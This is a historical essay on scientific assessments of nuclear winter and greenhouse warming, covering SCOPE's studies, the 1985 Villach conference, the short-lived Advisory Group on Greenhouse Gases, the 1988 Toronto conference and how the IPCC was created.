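The physical scientists and the biologists wrote separate volumes. In the first, the physical scientists assumed a war in which the two sides exploded about 6,000 megatons in more than 12,000 warheads, roughly half of the NATO and Warsaw Pact arsenals. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tonnes of TNT.) The number of explosions over cities and industrial centres was the most important assumption about the war, because the fuel for fires is concentrated there. SCOPE's *Executive Summary* of the volume explains that the authors sought a "middle ground" between minimum and worst cases.

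They first estimated how much material could burn. The cities and suburbs of Europe, North America and the Soviet Union held more than ten billion tonnes of wood and paper, and a few billion tonnes of oil, plastics, asphalt and similar materials. If about a quarter of each caught fire, the smoke might total as much as a few hundred million tonnes. They assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50 per cent of it on the first day, but called this a major uncertainty in every assessment so far, because nobody had measured fires that large. They estimated that 50 to 150 million tonnes of smoke would remain in the air, including about 30 million tonnes of black soot.

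That much soot, spread over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, would reduce the sunlight at ground level by at least 90 per cent. It would do far less to stop infrared radiation from escaping, which is roughly the greenhouse effect in reverse. If the war came between spring and early autumn, temperatures in the interior of continents could fall by 20 to 40°C within days under dense patches of smoke. Average summer temperatures could drop to those of autumn or early winter for weeks or longer. A war in winter would have much less effect at first.

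Sunlight would also heat the smoke, lifting it above the height where rain forms. Some of it might stay there for a year or more and keep the whole planet several degrees cooler. Nitrogen oxides from the fireballs could destroy 10 to 30 per cent of the ozone over the northern hemisphere. The assessment found that radioactive fallout, which had dominated earlier public fears, was a more local danger. Lethal doses would cover about 7 per cent of the land of the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries if people took no shelter.

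### From temperature to food

Calculating lost harvests from those temperatures would have carried any error in the physics into the biologists' results, and the physics was still changing. The second volume of *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, by Harwell and Hutchinson, instead examined how much cold, darkness or drought a crop, an ecosystem or a country's food supply could withstand. Readers could then apply whatever climate estimate they found believable.

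Grain illustrates the method. A crop needs a certain total of warmth to ripen. In cooler weather it needs more days to ripen, but earlier frosts leave it fewer, so a modest drop in average temperature can leave no harvest. One cold spell at the wrong time can do the same. According to SCOPE's *Executive Summary* of the second volume, historical precedents, statistics, crop models and expert judgement all led to similar conclusions about how easily farming would fail.

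Much of the world would use up its food stocks before farming could recover, and wild ecosystems could not feed the survivors. The scientists concluded that most of the world's population would be at risk of starvation, including people in countries that had taken no part in the war. Even with no change in climate, the loss of trade and transport would endanger a large share of humanity.

SCOPE's *Introduction* to the volume records that people often asked why anyone needed to study the environmental effects of a nuclear war when the explosions alone would kill hundreds of millions. The finding about countries outside the war seems a sufficient answer, because it gave countries such as India and Brazil a direct interest in a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union.

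### How governments used the nuclear report

The steering committee had agreed at the outset to leave out questions of public policy, and it held a separate meeting in Italy in 1984 for scientists and scholars of ethics. It also did not estimate how likely a war was. It did use some emotional language in the foreword, where it wrote that to play down the environmental effects would be "a fundamental disservice to the future of global civilization".

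ICSU had also wanted an account the public could read, and SCOPE commissioned a less technical one, apparently Dotto's *Planet Earth in Jeopardy* (1986).

The committee made one institutional proposal, that an international group of scientists periodically reappraise the findings and report to governments and citizens. Governments did not set up such a group. The US Defense Department had already told Congress in March 1985 that the possibility of a nuclear winter supported its existing policy of deterrence. A group of UN experts reported on the subject in 1988 and then disbanded. Fear of nuclear winter probably added to the pressure for arms control in the late 1980s, but SCOPE's influence is hard to separate from that of the scientists who had publicised the idea since 1983. The UN General Assembly did not vote to create a panel of scientists on the effects of nuclear war until December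 2024, and the panel's report is due in 2027.

Modellers meanwhile found both milder and more severe effects. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found a milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a model that included the upper atmosphere and the deep ocean. They found that 150 million tonnes of smoke would lower the global average temperature by 7 to 8°C and that the cooling would last for years, which is worse than SCOPE's long-term estimate. Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that famine after a war that produced that much smoke could kill more than five billion people. By contrast, a team at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, argued in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had assumed. The dispute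 is still mainly about how much cities would burn and how high the smoke would rise, the same questions that troubled SCOPE's authors in 1986.

### The two assessments as models

The nuclear study seems to have handled uncertainty better of the two. Its vulnerability method produced a conclusion that did not depend on settling the physics, because even the lower estimates of cooling were enough to ruin harvests. Bolin's group lacked the crop data to do the same for climate change. The method's weakness is that it does not estimate how likely the harm is.

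The carbon dioxide study had the advantage that anyone could check it. Keeling's instruments produced a new figure every year, which gave governments a reason to ask for an updated assessment. By contrast, SCOPE acknowledged that many effects of a nuclear war would remain uncertain unless one took place.

UNEP and WMO had paid for the carbon dioxide report and could take it to their member governments, whereas ENUWAR had no intergovernmental partner. ENUWAR had a broader range of scientists and took at least as much care, so the quality of the work is unlikely to explain why nothing followed. Even a partner might not have been enough, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over their weapons directly with each other, and neither had much reason to let an international panel examine its war plans.

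## What the 1985 Villach conference concluded and why it called for policy

The scientists who met at Villach from 9 to 15 October 1985 used the SCOPE report on carbon dioxide as their summary of the science. Franz counts 89 of them, from 29 countries and the three sponsors, UNEP, WMO and ICSU. They included Bolin, the American oceanographer Roger Revelle and the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe. According to the City of Villach's *Villach schreibt Klima-Geschichte*, the meeting attracted so little attention that the archives hold no photograph of it.

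### How the sponsors set up the meeting

Each sponsor chose some of the participants. UNEP and WMO tended to pick scientists who worked for governments, and ICSU mostly picked academics, but all of them came in a personal capacity. James Bruce, who chaired the conference, was the assistant deputy minister in charge of Canada's Atmospheric Environment Service. He told Franz that the organisers had asked participants to shed their national policy perspectives and consider the problem as a global one. (The International Science Council names Bolin as chairman, perhaps because he had chaired the 1980 meeting.)

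Bruce asked the participants for a consensus statement on the science and for recommendations to governments and international agencies. They spent one day presenting and debating the science. Bruce recalled that there was very little dissent because the participants considered the SCOPE report the best assessment available. That left most of the week for discussing uncertainties, research priorities and what countries might do together.

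The sponsors' representatives wanted different things from the meeting. Tolba urged participants to recommend an international coordinating committee on greenhouse gases. He also wanted a wider debate on the costs and benefits of "a radical shift away from fossil fuel consumption". James Dooge, speaking for ICSU, hoped the conference would provide a first foundation for national and international policies. WMO's Donald Smith was more cautious and asked mainly for a clear statement of current knowledge and guidance on research.

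### The statement and recommendations

Participants at Villach believed that in the first half of the twenty-first century a rise in global temperature "could occur which is greater than any in Man's history". This is the conference's best-known sentence, and *History of the greenhouse effect*, by Jones and Henderson-Sellers, quotes it from the foreword to SCOPE's book.

Some later versions replace "could" with firmer wording. *Villach Konferenz*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), prints the English sentence beside a German one in which the world must expect such a warming. The International Science Council attaches the end of the sentence to a separate conclusion, in which participants did expect greenhouse gases to cause "a significant warming" during the century. The participants therefore expected warming and thought it possible that the warming would be unprecedented.

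Participants estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in all greenhouse gases, would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C and raise the sea by 20 to 140 centimetres. Both upper limits were lower than SCOPE's. The equivalent doubling might come as early as 2030. *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU* (1986), by WMO's Potter, gave the same temperature range for the warming possible by 2050, which ignores the decades the oceans take to heat up. Participants found the warming so far consistent with the predictions, but wrote that it "cannot be ascribed in a scientifically rigorous manner" to greenhouse gases alone.

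John Maunder, the only New Zealander at the conference, helped write the finding that greenhouse gases were likely to be the most important cause of climate change over the next century. Many years later, in *Villach and climate change*, he recalled that he and a few colleagues had had some misgivings about it.

The participants also agreed on three general conclusions, which All Our Yesterdays' *Forty years ago today (Oct 15, 1985) a clear loud climate warning* (2025) reprints. The first was about long-term projects such as dams, irrigation schemes and coastal defences. Their planners assumed that past climate was a reliable guide to the future, so an engineer might use old rainfall records to decide how large a flood a dam must withstand. The participants wrote that this was "no longer a good assumption" and that better estimates of future climate were urgently needed.

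The second conclusion tied climate change to problems governments were already dealing with. Burning less coal and oil to reduce acid rain would also reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and releasing fewer CFCs would protect the ozone layer and slow warming. The third was that some warming now appeared inevitable, but government policies on energy and emissions could profoundly affect how fast and how much the planet warmed.

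Participants recommended that governments take these findings into account in their policies and give the public more information about greenhouse gases. They also wanted scientists and policymakers to start comparing possible policies together. They asked UNEP, WMO and ICSU to set up a task force on greenhouse gases, ensure that scientists reassessed the subject periodically, and start considering a global convention if the three organisations thought it necessary.

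This was a fairly modest programme. Participants did not ask for any particular cut in emissions, and they left it to the sponsors to decide whether to pursue a treaty. But the programme went well beyond the 1980 Villach meeting, where scientists thought it premature to plan for managing carbon dioxide.

### How much of the science was new

Villach has a reputation as the place where the science changed. In a 2005 article excerpted in All Our Yesterdays' *October 15, 1985* (2022), the science writer Fred Pearce wrote that the greenhouse effect had been a subject for specialised physicists until the conference. Jill Jäger, who helped edit SCOPE's book, wrote with Timothy O'Riordan in 1996 that the conference had achieved an international scientific consensus on how serious the problem might be, and that this consensus moved the problem onto the political agenda.

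Franz tested the claim by comparing SCOPE's report and the conference's conclusions with earlier assessments on four points.

| | Before 1985 | SCOPE report | Villach conference, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual warming from a doubling | 1.5–4.5°C (US National Academy of Sciences, 1979) | 1.5–5.5°C | 1.5–4.5°C |
| Expected date | Carbon dioxide doubles somewhat sooner than in SCOPE's report | Carbon dioxide doubles between about 2050 and some time after 2100; all gases reach the equivalent possibly in the 2020s | All gases reach the equivalent as early as 2030 |
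| Role of other gases | Research and controls should not focus on carbon dioxide alone (US National Research Council, 1983) | About half as much warming as carbon dioxide | Already almost as important as carbon dioxide |
| Recommended response | More research (Villach, 1980; US National Research Council, 1983) | Too little data to set limits on the other gases | Use the findings in policy; set up a task force; consider a convention if necessary |

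She found that the science was nearly the same as before. The conference's temperature range was the one the US academy had given six years earlier, and people who had disagreed with the predictions before the conference still disagreed afterwards. But the recommendations had changed a great deal. Only two years before the conference, the US National Research Council had found the uncertainties too great to justify quick action on fossil fuels.

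Franz's comparison is convincing on each estimate taken separately, but it may understate how different the overall message was for planners. Forecasts for carbon dioxide alone put a doubling in the later twenty-first century. The conference included the other greenhouse gases and put the equivalent change at 2030, within the working life of a dam then under construction. This made the forecast matter more to engineers, although it required no new discovery.

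The numbers alone could not determine what governments should do. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told a US Senate hearing in 1988 that this was a value judgement, which depended on whether people feared rapid climate change more than spending money now to guard against it. Scientists who had avoided such judgements in 1980 were ready to make one in 1985, and the evidence suggests several reasons for the change.

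### Why participants were ready to recommend policy

Participants mention the earlier date more than any other reason. Bruce called the other greenhouse gases "the biggest buzz of the conference". Jäger remembered people realising that significant change could come in their own lifetimes. Tolba cited the 2030 date in his speech, and Smith mentioned nearly 290 man-made substances in the lower atmosphere that could add to the warming.

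The idea was not new, but Franz thinks it was news to many participants who were not climate specialists. She notes that the debate soon returned almost entirely to carbon dioxide and fossil fuels. Nobody organised cattle ranchers or rice farmers, whose work releases methane. She concludes that the finding mattered mainly because it justified urgency. That seems right, but if the finding persuaded the scientists to call for policy, it was still an important cause of that call.

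Freedom from national mandates is a weaker explanation, though it helps account for the difference between Villach and the 1983 American report. Congress had commissioned that report under a law on carbon-intensive fuels, and the Department of Energy managed the research, so the committee concentrated on carbon dioxide. The Villach participants didn't have to consider whether a particular legislature would accept their conclusions. Jäger told the City of Villach that they could talk openly about solutions because they had come as scientists and were under no political pressure to keep quiet. But the experts at the 1979 World Climate Conference had also attended in a personal capacity, and the same three sponsors had convened the 1980 meeting. Both groups mainly asked for more research, so independence alone can't explain the change in 1985.

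The mix of participants probably mattered more. The group included biologists, engineers and government scientists who had not worked much on climate but had to think about its practical consequences. Officials at home had already raised questions with some of them. One from the Canadian province of Alberta had asked Bruce whether it was "throwing good money after bad" to bail out drought-stricken farms in an area that might simply stay dry. According to Bruce, the group came to see that people all over the world were making decisions that assumed a stable climate. This became the conference's first general conclusion. Pier Vellinga, a Dutch coastal engineer who joined the follow-up work soon after the conference, similarly realised that even the lowest predictions would transform his whole field.

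The recommendations reflect Tolba's influence, since the task force resembles the committee he had requested. The other sponsors also wanted policy advice, which was part of why they had invited the scientists. Still, WMO had asked the 1979 conference whether to convene ministers, and the participants had not recommended it, so a sponsor's request was evidently not enough when the participants were unwilling.

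### The ozone convention as a precedent

In March 1985, seven months before Villach, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and scientists feared that CFCs would destroy part of it. UNEP's Governing Council had started work on the problem more than ten years earlier. A working group then needed seven meetings over three years to draft the convention.

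In *Facing a Distant Threat*, his speech opening the Vienna conference, Tolba (1985) called the ozone treaty the first global convention on a problem that still seemed far in the future. Scientists had not yet recorded a statistically significant loss of total ozone, and their theories kept changing, sometimes between one meeting of the working group and the next. Tolba argued that governments should act anyway, because by the time they had proof it might be too late. Advocates of a climate treaty could make the same argument. Peter Usher, who represented UNEP in the ozone negotiations, told Franz that their success had given UNEP a niche brokering conventions, which it wanted to keep. Tolba had climate change in mind for the next one.

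The precedent was weaker than it may have looked at the time. The Vienna Convention was a framework in which governments agreed to cooperate against a distant danger. They still had to negotiate the protocols that would limit CFCs. Tolba also acknowledged that the first reductions in CFCs had been easy to bear because many of the uses were frivolous. Production in 1983 was 21 per cent below its 1974 peak because manufacturers had put much less into spray cans, even though other uses had grown. Coal and oil did not have many frivolous uses that could be cut as easily.

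All Our Yesterdays suggests that the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole gave atmospheric scientists the credibility to push for action on carbon dioxide. That may be true of the years after Villach, but it is a weaker explanation for the conference. Potter listed the Antarctic ozone losses among results that scientists had presented since Villach, so the treaty is more likely than the ozone hole to have influenced the participants.

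### Thomas Malone's reversal

Franz closely associates Thomas Malone, who represented ICSU on the nuclear winter study, with the National Research Council's 1983 report. In 1984 Malone told Congress that the evidence on climate change called for "caution not panic". In his concluding remarks at Villach, he announced that he was reversing the position he had held a year or so before and now thought governments should begin the "long, tedious and sensitive" work of drafting a climate treaty, which would cover energy as well as emissions.

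The 1983 report had advised caution partly because of scientific uncertainty and partly because its committee doubted that countries could agree. Controls on carbon dioxide would work only if the major nations negotiated a global policy, and the committee could think of few environmental agreements between many countries that had succeeded. It named the ozone layer, whaling and acid rain as problems on which even modest progress took decades. It also saw little reason for the Soviet Union to take part.

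Malone himself mainly credited the other greenhouse gases. He called it a surprise that they had added about half as much warming as carbon dioxide, which brought serious consequences forward by several decades. Franz points out that the 1983 report had already covered these gases and still recommended caution. Malone also mentioned better climate models, new attention to the effects on ecosystems, and a growing recognition that people could change the whole planet. He took the ozone agreement as a sign of that recognition.

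Of these developments, only the Vienna Convention directly contradicted part of the 1983 argument, because the committee had used ozone as an example of how slow such work would be. However, Ramanathan's improved estimates for the other gases came out in the same year, so Malone may well have been right about his own reasons. He probably needed both, since the convention made a treaty look possible, but it was worth the trouble only with an earlier date.

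### The participants' view and later reassessments

Jäger has continued to describe the conference as a scientific turning point. In a 2014 BBC interview quoted by the International Science Council, she said that a problem people had thought was a hundred years away was suddenly "coming within the next generation". Bolin remembered the same sudden urgency. Both are good witnesses to what persuaded the participants, but they seem less reliable on how new it was. Bolin also remembered the finding as larger than it was. He later wrote that the other gases had proved as important as carbon dioxide, but his own report had put their effect at about half that of carbon dioxide.

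Some of the disagreement with Franz comes from different uses of the word "consensus". She shows that scientists already agreed on the main numbers, but Jäger and O'Riordan meant agreement that the problem was potentially serious, which a conference can produce without new numbers. Scientists may have reached that agreement before 1985 too, since Peter Liss recalled that they had convinced themselves of it at Villach in 1980. The clearest change in 1985 was that scientists were willing to tell governments to act.

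WMO and UNEP later took a similar view of the conference, writing in a preface to an IPCC volume that their joint work on climate had "reached a decision stage" there. But All Our Yesterdays quotes the climate scientist Tom Wigley, by way of Pearce, as calling Villach a "waffly non-event" whose influence people had grossly exaggerated.

Hulme (2025), in the Princeton lecture *Framing ‘the Climate Issue’ 40 Years After the 1985 Villach Conference*, asked what the world had achieved since the conference and what remained to be done. All Our Yesterdays found that the response to Villach had varied widely between countries. In Australia, greenhouse warming was off the agenda of a council of environment ministers from after 1981 until June 1986, when a government scientist gave them a presentation based on Villach. In Britain, the conference had little effect.

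The organisers did little to spread the message, although participants had asked for better public information. Bruce told Franz that WMO and UNEP had used the conference report mainly as an internal document. Elsewhere, its influence depended on individual scientists such as the one who briefed the Australian ministers.

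## The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases and why it was replaced

The participants at Villach had asked for a task force on greenhouse gases, and in July 1986 UNEP, WMO and ICSU agreed to create one, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG). It held its last meeting only four years later.

### Members and design

Each of the three sponsors nominated two experts. Agrawala lists the six as Bolin, Manabe, the Soviet modeller Golitsyn, the Canadian climatologist Kenneth Hare, the Egyptian ecologist Mohamed Kassas, and Gordon Goodman, who directed the Beijer Institute, an environmental research centre in Stockholm. In some accounts the group has seven members, even though each sponsor still has only two nominees. The seventh was probably James Dooge, who had spoken for ICSU at Villach. Agrawala does not list him, but he wrote to WMO about the group's future in 1990, which suggests that he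 had some role in it.

The sponsors gave the group no budget, did not require it to report to governments or even to their own governing bodies, and did not define which questions it should cover. The Villach recommendation did little to clarify the group's scope, since a task force that might one day "initiate if necessary" the consideration of a treaty could reasonably have worked on science, policy or law. Bolin later recalled being very ambivalent about the work because the group had "no money and no muscle".

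The lack of a reporting duty was probably the most damaging of these gaps. A report to WMO's congress would at least have reached government officials. The AGGG's advice went to the heads of WMO, UNEP and ICSU, who could choose whether to pass it on. One observer compared the group's members to private consultants to these three executives. Pearce and Mahony (2023) likewise describe a small, underfunded group that was arguably too far from the policy process to be effective.

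### The workshops at Villach and Bellagio

At the AGGG's first meeting, Goodman proposed two workshops on how governments might respond to climate change. He raised the money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which had also supported the nuclear winter study. Hecht and Tirpak, two American environmental officials, write in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* that UNEP commissioned the Beijer Institute to organise the meetings. Both accounts can be true if UNEP authorised the workshops and the fund paid for them.

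Goodman planned the workshops with two American scientists and a steering committee of seven. The scientists were George Woodwell, director of the Woods Hole Research Center, and Michael Oppenheimer, who ran the atmosphere programme at the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning organisation. Of these ten organisers, only Goodman, Bolin and Hare belonged to the AGGG. Many of the AGGG's other members were too busy to contribute much.

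The first workshop met at Villach from 28 September to 2 October 1987, with fifty scientists and technical experts from eleven countries. The second met at Bellagio in Italy that November. According to Franz, the steering committee and fourteen others attended, including officials from the environment agencies of the United States and the Netherlands and from the cabinet offices of Sweden and West Germany.

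Both workshops started from the 1985 conclusions and added little to the science. The participants asked how much change ecosystems and societies could tolerate. They looked at how fast temperature and sea level had changed in the past and what damage faster change would do. They then chose a maximum rate of change and worked out what emissions would keep the world within that limit.

They proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. This figure came mainly from ecologists who had studied how fast particular tree species could migrate. A forest spreads only as quickly as its seeds travel and its seedlings mature, so if the climate that suits it moves towards the poles faster than that, trees die at the warm edge before others can establish themselves at the cool one. For sea level, they proposed a maximum rise of between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade, based on evidence of how well countries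 could cope. Pier Vellinga contributed the Dutch experience of coastal defence.

A century of change at these limits would bring 1°C of warming and 20 to 50 centimetres of sea-level rise. The warming is below the 1985 conference's lowest estimate for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the sea-level rise is in the lower part of the conference's range. A limit on the rate also leaves open when the warming should stop, which matters more for ice sheets and coasts than for trees.

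The participants assumed that governments would make the CFC reductions already planned for 2010. To hold warming to 0.2°C per decade, emissions of the gases other than carbon dioxide would have to fall by 50 to 66 per cent, which they thought existing technology could achieve. To hold it to 0.1°C, carbon dioxide emissions might have to fall by up to 66 per cent as well. They listed five ways to do this: using energy more efficiently, using alternative energy sources, switching to fuels that release less carbon dioxide, reversing deforestation, and disposing of carbon dioxide in the deep ocean. They concluded that the lower limit could not be met without significantly reducing fossil fuel use.

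The workshops carried the AGGG's name, but Agrawala stresses that the limits did not come from the group the sponsors had appointed. Oppenheimer agrees in *How the IPCC Got Started*. He thinks the AGGG's main accomplishment was perhaps to give official auspices to a more activist circle, in which he includes himself, Goodman, Woodwell, Jäger and William Clark of Harvard. This arrangement produced results, but nobody with a mandate from governments backed them.

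### The argument over limits

Agrawala, writing ten years after the workshops, makes two objections to the Bellagio figures. First, he doubts that anyone could draw a single threshold for natural and economic systems everywhere, though one may exist for a particular species or stretch of coast. Second, calling one rate of warming tolerable and a slightly higher one dangerous is a value judgement, which in his view scientists were not qualified to make.

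The participants had an answer to both. They had discussed the uncertainties at length, and they thought most responses would come too late if governments waited for the uncertainties to become acceptably small. Several told Franz that they had deliberately chosen targets as yardsticks for government action. A minister who knows only how much warming to expect cannot tell whether an energy policy is adequate. With a limit, the minister can work out what the policy has to achieve, and the public can see whether it does.

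The reply seems right about the usefulness of targets, but it does not answer the second objection. Scientists can calculate what each limit would require and what damage it would probably avoid. Those calculations do not settle how much damage to accept in return for cheaper energy, and expertise on the migration of trees gives nobody special authority to decide that. The workshops would have been easier to defend if they had set out several limits, with the cost and consequences of each, and left the choice to governments.

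Governments also had to face the question of how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere ought to contain. Hecht and Tirpak point out that the US National Academy of Sciences had asked it as early as 1977, and that it returned in the stated objective of the 1992 climate convention. In that treaty, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but they did not specify the level.

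### The Toronto conference

Goodman also had a route to governments through the World Commission on Environment and Development, which he advised on energy. The UN General Assembly had created the commission in 1983 under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Several people who knew the work credit Goodman with drafting the climate material in its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*. That material relied almost entirely on the 1985 Villach findings. The publisher reprinted the report six times in its first year, so Goodman probably reached more officials through Brundtland's commission than through the AGGG.

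Canada also used the commission's hearings to offer, in May 1986, to host a conference on the atmosphere. By February 1987 the planners had decided to use the results of the coming workshops. Howard Ferguson, the conference director, sat on the workshops' steering committee. Jäger wrote the background paper, which the organisers used to brief the working group chairs in advance.

The World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere met in Toronto from 27 to 30 June 1988. Franz counts 341 delegates from 46 countries.

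| Delegates | Number |
|---|---|
| Politicians and ambassadors | 20 |
| Senior officials, policy advisers and legal advisers | 118 |
| Physical scientists | 73 |
| Industry representatives and energy specialists | 50 |
| Environmental activists | 50 |
| Social scientists | 30 |

Physical scientists thus made up about a fifth of those present, whereas they had dominated the 1985 meeting. The conference also happened to fall during a heat wave in the United States, a few days after the NASA scientist James Hansen had told the Senate he was 99 per cent certain that the warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance. So many reporters came to Toronto that the organisers had to open extra press rooms.

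Delegates warned that the consequences of changing the atmosphere could be second only to those of a global nuclear war. They called for a framework treaty and an initial global goal of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005.

Participants disagree about where the 20 per cent figure came from. Some say that environmental groups hijacked the conference and imposed it. Others credit the working group on energy, whose leading members included José Goldemberg, an advocate of efficiency and renewable energy, and Wolf Häfele, an advocate of nuclear power. That group calculated that greater efficiency could cut emissions by 10 per cent and cleaner sources of energy by another 10 per cent. A third account is that the figure was a compromise between the cut of more than 60 per cent in the Bellagio calculations and some countries' wish to do almost nothing.

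Franz thinks that the energy group and the environmental groups both contributed to the 20 per cent target set at Toronto. The energy group's arithmetic provides at least a reason for the number, but the group was estimating what countries could manage, while the Bellagio figure was based on what forests could tolerate. The science therefore contributed little to the Toronto target. The delegates took from Bellagio the idea of a numerical target with a date, and environmental groups and some governments were still using the 20 per cent figure as a benchmark nearly a decade later.

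### "Death by starvation"

The AGGG held its third meeting in Toronto straight after the conference, ending on 2 July 1988. In a 1999 article, quoted at length in All Our Yesterdays' *July 2, 1988* (2026), Agrawala calls Toronto the beginning of the end for the group. Many of the official members, who had played only marginal parts, now dropped out entirely.

Some of the advisory group's work continued. The group had received the workshop report in late 1987 and set up three working groups to take it further. The Stockholm Environment Institute, the Beijer Institute's successor, published their results in four volumes in 1990, but these got little attention because the IPCC published its first assessment the same year.

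The AGGG met for the last time during the Second World Climate Conference, held in Geneva from 29 October to 7 November 1990 (Stein, 1991, *Report on the Second World Climate Conference*). That November, Dooge wrote to ask WMO either to abolish the group or to give it formal funding and a clearly defined role. He received no reply, according to an extract from Agrawala's article in All Our Yesterdays' *November 3, 1990* (2023). The sponsors never formally closed the group, and Dooge described its end as "death by starvation".

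### What a small expert group does better and worse

In his 1999 article, Agrawala explains the group's rise and fall using a cycle of public attention that Anthony Downs described in 1972. People discover a problem with alarm and feel enthusiastic about solving it, but the enthusiasm fades once they realise what a solution would cost. The AGGG belonged to the first stage, when a few experts, international organisations and environmental groups briefly had a near monopoly on climate change as an international issue. Governments did not vet their drafts and industry had not yet organised against them, so they could propose new kinds of goals, such as a tolerable rate of warming or a percentage cut in emissions. A body that needed every government's consent would have found it much harder to propose either.

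The same freedom became a weakness once officials began to consider the costs of a climate policy. Those who would have to design and pay for it had little idea what the AGGG was doing and no say in its priorities, so they had no reason to defend its conclusions against an energy ministry or to find it money. The group also had only six members, too few to represent the world. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* recounts an exchange from the mid-1980s in which Stephen Schneider doubted that yet another assessment was worth the effort. Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part.

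Agrawala's account of the AGGG's weaknesses is persuasive for climate, but the AGGG is a poor test of small expert groups in general, because it lacked a budget, a defined task and a duty to report, all of which a group of six can have. Small scientific groups had served well enough in the early work on the ozone layer. Peter Usher of UNEP thought they could not do the same for climate, because ozone had become political only later, while climate change "was born in politics". If he was right, the AGGG would have lasted longer with better funding but would not have had much more authority.

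### Pushed aside or badly designed

WMO's governing bodies asked for an intergovernmental body in May and June 1987, nearly four months before the first workshop, when the AGGG had produced almost nothing that anyone could judge. This timing counts against the idea that governments looked for something better only after the group had failed. The United States was already dissatisfied with the group, and two of its three sponsors were soon working on its replacement, in effect pushing it aside.

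But its design made this easy. UNEP had paid for most of the SCOPE study and could presumably have found some money for six advisers, and a reporting duty would have cost nothing. Agrawala blames the sponsors' haste in the euphoria after Villach. He thinks with perfect hindsight they could have skipped the AGGG and started on an intergovernmental panel at once. They probably lost little time, however, since WMO's full congress, which had turned down a similar idea in 1979, did not meet until May 1987.

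## How the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was created, 1986–1988

UNEP's long-range plan of 1985 called for a climate convention, and after the Villach conference Mostafa Tolba began consulting WMO and ICSU about one. He also wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to take appropriate action. American officials were arguing about the letter a year before WMO's congress met in May 1987.

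The United States emitted the most greenhouse gases, paid the most towards the UN system, and had done the most climate research of any country, but it had no agreed position on the problem. Bodansky notes that its government participants had gone to Villach in 1985 without instructions. Tolba's letter made officials work out what they wanted.

### The split among American agencies

The National Climate Program Policy Board, an interagency committee created under a 1978 law, discussed the letter during 1986. Its members came from agencies that had published very different assessments. In 1983 the committee of the US National Research Council had called its cautious findings a flashing yellow light. *Past, Present and Future* (Hecht, 2014) describes an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study from the same year as a red light, because the EPA treated climate change as unavoidable and told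 countries to start looking for ways to lessen it.

The Department of Energy argued that the Villach conclusions could not justify a convention because government officials had not prepared them. This was formally correct, since everyone had attended in a personal capacity. Agrawala suspects that the department also objected out of resentment, which would explain why it cared so much about who had written the report. The department had been running its own climate assessment and competing with the Villach organisers for the same scientists, some of whom preferred the international work. Its officials had also tried to promote their assessment at Villach, with limited success.

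The Reagan White House thought the evidence was too inconclusive to justify expensive policies. The State Department and the EPA liked the idea of a convention, but they wanted governments to take part in an assessment first, to settle the contentious scientific points before negotiations began. The two had worked closely on the ozone layer, and Hecht and Tirpak write that the same alliance later helped to establish the IPCC.

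The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy would get official experts, and the White House would get more time. The State Department and the EPA would get other governments involved, which made an eventual treaty more likely. All of them could support the proposal without agreeing on whether there should ever be a treaty.

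### The decisions of May and June 1987

American officials passed the idea to WMO's secretariat. WMO's congress met in Geneva from 4 to 28 May, according to the United Nations' *World Meteorological Organization (WMO)* (1987). In Resolution 9, it recognised that greenhouse gases concerned several disciplines and agencies, and asked WMO's Executive Council, in vague terms, to arrange "appropriate mechanisms" for further work.

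The Executive Council, a smaller group that runs WMO between congresses, met about a week later. It asked WMO's secretary-general to work with Tolba on an intergovernmental mechanism for "scientific assessments of the magnitude, impact and potential timing of climate change", but did not include policy responses in the request. Agrawala says the United States strongly influenced this decision too.

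UNEP's Governing Council gave its support on 17 June. UNEP's *Global climate change* (1987), the text of that decision, attributes the request for a mechanism to WMO's congress, whereas Agrawala attributes it to the Executive Council. A WMO resolution from the following year cites both meetings. Probably the congress gave a general instruction and the Executive Council a specific one, and UNEP's delegates, meeting soon afterwards, treated them as a single decision. In UNEP's text, the secretary-general also explores the idea and consults governments before setting anything up. Skodvin dates the IPCC's establishment to 1987, but by then WMO had only asked for a body, which still had no name, members or terms of reference.

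UNEP's council separately asked Tolba to report on the full range of possible responses to climate change, taking into account the AGGG's findings. So in June 1987, UNEP's member governments apparently still expected the new mechanism to assess the science and the AGGG to contribute ideas about policy.

### Drafting the panel

Most of the design work took place in Washington, where officials from several agencies exchanged proposals over the following months. One proposal came from Alan Hecht, Bo Döös and others at the National Climate Program Office. Döös had worked with the intergovernmental panel for the 1979 weather experiment, and he suggested a similar "Intergovernmental Panel on the Assessment of Climate Change".

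The same arrangement had a different purpose in the new panel, because an assessment did not need the governments' ships. It was meant to make it harder for governments to disown findings that their own representatives had accepted. Skodvin knows of no earlier large scientific assessment with this design and considers it risky.

The agencies' draft proposed members from countries making major contributions to work on climate change, with adequate representation of every region. International organisations would be observers. The United States never formally submitted the draft, partly because its permanent representative at WMO opposed the idea. But WMO's staff, who had followed the drafting closely, took it over and discussed it with UNEP. On 25 March 1988 WMO's secretary-general, Godwin Obasi, sent a slightly modified version to member governments and asked whether they wished to be represented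 on an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change".

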